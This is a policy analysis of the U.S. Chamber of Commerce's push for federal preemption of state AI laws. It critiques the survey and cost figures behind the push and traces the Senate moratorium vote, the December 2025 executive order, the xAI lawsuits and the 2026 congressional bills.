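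Crenshaw has been making that second point directly to Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) told the state's Department of Law in October that its draft rules went beyond the statute in places, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this doesn't bind anyone later. He also complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of what compliance would cost, and asked for one. This is a good request, because in the debate over SB 205 neither the Chamber nor the state had an estimate built up firm by firm from the actual duties.

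### What small businesses told the Chamber

The article's other main source is an annual survey that C_TEC commissions from Teneo Research. Teneo's online survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025) covered 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees and ran from June 6 to June 26, 2025. The previous year's edition, which has the same title, covered 1,100 firms, with extra respondents from eight states.

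Crenshaw and Richards reported that 65% of small businesses worry about costs from "conflicting AI laws" at the state and local level. But the survey asked more broadly whether owners agreed that complying with different state laws "on privacy, AI, and technology", in states where they aren't headquartered, would raise their compliance and litigation costs. An owner thinking only of privacy law could have agreed. The statement mentioned only costs, and people tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them. A fairer survey would also have asked whether state AI laws protect small firms from bad products.

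The share who agreed rose by 14 points in a year, from 51% in 2024. Crenshaw called the 2025 result "the highest level of concern" the survey had found, in a statement quoted by CIO Dive. Some of the rise is probably real, since states were passing more laws and the moratorium was in the news during Teneo's survey. Some may come from the change in the sample. The 2025 respondents seem keener on technology than the typical American small business, since 37% said they used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform.

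The claim about cutting back on AI is less accurate. Teneo described rules that would require disclosure, risk assessments and human oversight, and asked owners what they would do if government enacted them. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that a third "would scale down AI use" and "another fifth" would be less likely to use it at all. But the 33% figure is for owners who said AI would become more expensive, while 29% said they would use fewer types of AI platform, 28% said they would use AI for fewer tasks, and 21% said they would be less likely to use it. Owners could choose several answers, so it is also wrong to call the 21% "another fifth".

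The survey may support a stronger claim than the one drawn from it. Only 6% chose "none of these", so if everyone picked at least one of the five answers, at least 61% must have picked some form of using AI less. But this only measures what owners expected to do about a hypothetical rule, and every answer except "none of these" was negative. Owners who expect to cut back may find that their software vendor handles most of the compliance, especially since 63% of the AI users rely mostly or entirely on tools from other companies.

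Most firms (86%) thought they were at least fairly well prepared for such laws. This includes 31% who said "very well" and 55% who said "fairly well"; the "fairly well" share was 38% in 2024. The Chamber emphasized that fewer than one in three firms were well prepared, which counts only those who said "very well". However, 95% expected some difficulty in complying.

The article also says that 82% of small businesses using AI added staff in the past year. This correlation is weak, since the survey's figures for growth in sales, profits and employment range from 77% to 82% both for firms that use one technology or none and for firms that use six or more. Even a large gap wouldn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing firm has more money to spend on new software, and AI use varies a lot by industry (77% in technology, 46% in manufacturing). To measure how AI laws affect hiring, a researcher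 would have to compare similar firms before and after a law took effect, in states with and without one. SB 205 can't provide that comparison, but its replacement might from 2027.

### Bill counts and California's compliance costs

"Over 1,100" is a fair count of the AI bills state legislators introduced in 2025. Ten days after the article, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted, or fewer than one in eight. New York legislators introduced 131 bills and enacted five, while Massachusetts legislators introduced 54 and enacted none. The data stop in July, so they miss bills governors signed later in the year, including in California, where many bills reach the governor in September.

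Even the count of 131 laws overstates how much companies have to reconcile. According to CSI, more than 40 states had passed AI laws on specific topics such as deepfakes or music copyright, but only four had anything like a general framework. The difficulty for a business depends on how many laws cover the same decision and how much their requirements differ, which a raw count doesn't measure.

The article's most concrete figure is the nearly $16,000 a year that California's rules on automated decisions, privacy and cybersecurity will supposedly cost small businesses in the state. For the 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere, Crenshaw and Richards warned of an "interstate innovation tax" that would make a coffee shop owner hesitate to use AI to expand.

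Very few coffee shops would pay the $16,000. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules reach only businesses covered by the state's privacy law. Broadly, a company has to do business in California and meet one of three tests: it has revenue above roughly $26 million a year; it buys, sells or shares personal data on at least 100,000 Californians or California households; or it gets half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. The count of 29.2 million small businesses must include self-employed people, since the country has only about six million firms with employees. If all 29.2 million paid $16,000, the bill would be about $467 billion a year. The $16,000 figure may be reasonable for a small company that trades heavily in personal data, but it is a poor guide to what small businesses in general would pay.

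CCIA's own headline estimate, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, has a more basic flaw. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracting, assuming uniform rules would raise AI adoption among professional services contractors by 20%. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA calculated it by taking a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and applying the usual federal tax share of 17.3% to the extra GDP in each year.

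The $600 billion figure is a calculation of what AI is worth to the Treasury. Crediting all of it to preemption assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP as long as states could regulate it, but CCIA argues only that state laws would slow adoption. If preemption preserved a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be $56 billion, and CCIA offers no evidence on whether a tenth is too high or too low. Crenshaw and Richards didn't use the $600 billion figure, and their national estimates are much lower.

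## The record in Congress, the White House and the states, 2025 to 2026

Congress has not passed any of the preemption proposals of 2025 and 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, but the measure came much closer to becoming law than that margin suggests.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The House had passed an outright ban on enforcing state AI laws, which was vulnerable under the Byrd rule. In early June 2025 Senator Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money, which affects the budget more directly. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that only states that backed off AI regulation could have received subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. On June 21 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that the new version could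 stay in the bill.

Senators then argued about which money the condition covered. The bill added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new money, and MacDonough asked him to make that clear in the text. On June 25, Senator Cantwell complained that revised language still applied the condition to the whole $42 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The difference mattered because a large state could have given up its share of $500 million to keep its AI laws, but hardly any state would have given up its share of $42 billion.

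Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Blackburn. It cut the term to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the broadband condition stayed. Critics noticed that a law could still lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A state that required chatbots to check users' ages, for example, might have had to persuade a court that the burden was reasonable. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the wording could cause many lawsuits and a new patchwork.

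Blackburn withdrew within a day, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted on the amendment after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted to keep it.

Blackburn's change of mind probably decided the outcome. Republicans held 53 seats, and Andrews counts her among four Republicans who openly opposed the provision from the start. If those four had joined all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, the amendment to strike would have passed by 51 to 49. With Blackburn on the other side, it would have failed on a tie. Cruz's claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" is too strong, since on these numbers he might have needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote. But Jim Steyer of Common Sense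 Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also said the moratorium had looked hours earlier as if it might survive. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's supporters were going to lose anyway and had little reason to vote for it on the record.

A senator could also reject a moratorium and still want a national framework, as Cantwell said she did. The compromise would have faced trouble in the House too. The House had passed its first version of the bill by a single vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who refused to support a final bill containing the AI provision.

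The Republican objections are better evidence than the final count. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* quotes their complaint that Congress was "burying" it in a larger bill "without a thoughtful public debate". A stand-alone bill would have met that complaint, but the governors also wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy", and a federal ceiling conflicts with that. Blackburn made a more practical objection, telling the Senate that it "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". Her argument would weaken if Congress passed some rules.

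The Chamber had backed the ten-year version in its June 9 letter. To win over these Republicans, a later proposal would have to include federal rules, displace fewer state laws, or both.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defense bill, which attracts measures that would struggle alone because Congress passes it every year. Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate. The leaders dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected. They hadn't published an agreed text, so it isn't clear which state laws they would have displaced or for how long. Crenshaw and Richards made the Chamber's case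 for a national rule that month in their article on the costs of state laws.

Trump acted without Congress on December 11 by signing Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal state laws, and the order doesn't itself preempt any, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast, it also barred states with such laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband networks. This revived, on a smaller scale, the kind of condition the Senate had struck five months earlier. The order has no fixed term, but a later president could revoke it.

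Crenshaw responded the same day in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce statement (2025). He commended Trump for "working to address the growing challenge" of state AI laws but called it "essential that Congress act" to make a national policy permanent. He was right that the order wasn't enough, because companies must still obey every state law that a court hasn't blocked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested every federal preemption effort since the order, likewise argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

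In March 2026, the White House recommended a law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, applauded Trump's vision of "a single national AI framework" and promised to work with members of both parties (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The recommendations did not override any state laws by themselves, and Congress hasn't enacted them.

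### Two lawsuits, no ruling on preemption

The Justice Department has backed xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, in challenges to two state laws. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued over Colorado SB 205, the only state law named in Trump's order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims in the suit, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

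The Justice Department joined the case later that month. It objected that SB 205 requires companies to prevent discrimination but exempts algorithms meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court later paused all enforcement at the parties' joint request, as the compliance software company Secure Privacy notes, so the pause was not a ruling on whether SB 205 was constitutional. Colorado then replaced the law.

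The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce realistic nude images from ordinary photographs. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, days before it took effect, and the Justice Department filed in xAI's support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

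Even an xAI victory in Minnesota would not give the Chamber a national standard. xAI's claim rests on the First Amendment, which limits Congress as well as the states, so a ruling for xAI could make a similar federal law harder to defend. The subject is also awkward for the Chamber because its favorite example of good federal AI legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, targets the spread of the same kind of image.

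### What the states passed meanwhile

States kept legislating throughout this period. The major laws include:

- **Texas, June 2025:** Governor Greg Abbott signed a law against building or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm, nine days before the Senate vote.
- **California SB 53, September 2025:** Developers of the most powerful models must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
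- **New York's RAISE Act, December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed this similar law about a week after Trump's executive order.
- **Illinois SB 315, 2026:** This is a third law on the safety of frontier models, as people in the field call the most advanced ones.
- **Connecticut SB 5, 2026:** Governor Ned Lamont signed this broad AI law although the trade group CCIA asked for a veto.

Colorado's replacement for SB 205 and Minnesota's nudification ban also date from 2026. After the Senate vote, Thierer predicted that California and New York would "now take the lead in shaping national AI policy". He was largely right about frontier models, since the next federal bills adopted much of what those states already required. But the two states' frontier-model laws apply to only a few very large developers, so they are poor evidence for the Chamber's claim that state rules burden small businesses.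 The laws in Colorado and Connecticut matter more to its wider membership.

### From a three-year ceiling to a floor

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who had taken opposite sides on the moratorium, made the most serious attempt at compromise. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and violations of the bill's safety requirements would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day.

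Trahan's office said the draft would preempt part of California's law on labeling AI content and the state's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. It said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, though state attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version.

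This answered the main complaint about the moratorium, that it offered no federal rules, but many opponents still rejected the draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter, accepted that some provisions were worthwhile but said Congress could pass them on their own merits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it preempted so much. Industry and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). TechNet, a network of technology executives, was more welcoming and said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation". The Chamber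 does not appear to have taken a public position.

On July 23 the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on the use and deployment of AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

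The preemption had become narrower, but also permanent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that it had no end date, and that it would override state rules immediately while the independent auditors meant to check developers' safety work would take years to become established. The second objection is strong, because neither the states nor the auditors could check that work in the meantime.

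The sponsors had adopted some of the Chamber's language. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte promised a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", but the Chamber does not appear to have published a position on this bill either. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

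On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under that approach, developers would still have to meet California's standard wherever it was stricter, a situation Crenshaw wants a national law to end.

All three versions would have left most of the Chamber's complaints about state laws unresolved. Its main examples, SB 205 and California's rules on automated decisions, largely concern businesses that use AI. Those businesses would have gained very little from a federal law about training enormous models. That may help explain the Chamber's silence, though it hasn't said so.

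### What the Chamber asked for instead

Crenshaw had called for a national policy since May 2025, so the Chamber's goal stayed much the same after the moratorium failed, but it now asked Congress to write federal rules and displace state ones at the same time. The Chamber's most concrete request in 2026 was a privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), which Crenshaw endorsed on June 3 in his statement to a House subcommittee.

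The bill contains the "related to" wording that Crenshaw prefers and gives individuals no right to sue. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce statement, he defended the bar on private suits by pointing to more than 4,000 lawsuits that used old wiretapping laws against companies for ordinary website tools such as cookies. The number shows that lawyers will use a private right to sue, but not how many of the suits had merit.

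The SECURE Data Act could also displace some state AI rules. A court would probably find that California's rules on automated decisions, which the state wrote under its privacy law, are "related to" data privacy. The bill would replace them with a narrower protection, the right to opt out of automated profiling. A business that uses AI might therefore gain more from this privacy bill than from either of the Obernolte-Trahan proposals.

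On June 30, Marty Durbin repeated the endorsement on the Chamber's behalf before the same subcommittee. In *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, Durbin (2026) also asked for a risk-based national AI framework. Durbin repeated Richards's argument for relying on existing laws first, and added that new harms without a remedy might need targeted safeguards. In the AI portion, Durbin praised a bill to promote open-source models but mentioned neither the Great American AI Act nor a moratorium.

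Durbin accepted that AI used for decisions about health care, housing and employment should face different rules from routine business analytics. Colorado's SB 205 made much the same distinction. The Chamber and Colorado therefore disagree less about which uses deserve special attention than about what companies should have to do and which government should decide.

In October the Chamber made a related argument to New York's City Council, which was considering ten AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026), a senior director at C_TEC, objected to a bill requiring outside validation before a company could sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz also opposed private lawsuits and bounties for whistleblowers, but supported protecting employees who report real safety concerns in good faith.

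He also suggested that the council consider whether it needed the bills, now that New York State had enacted the RAISE Act. The Chamber was citing a state law as a reason for a city not to legislate while asking Congress to override state laws. The two positions are consistent if the Chamber wants as few governments as possible making rules. But the RAISE Act covers only the largest developers, so it is a weak reason to drop city rules on ordinary chatbots or advertisements.

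### Prospects in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (December 7, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the new majorities could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

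A Democratic bill would probably contain the federal protections that the moratorium lacked. It would need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that it would also have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Trahan's revision suggests that Democrats may insist on a floor, while Trump has asked for a single standard. If neither side gives way, state laws will stay in force, so states that want to keep them have less need to compromise than the Chamber does.
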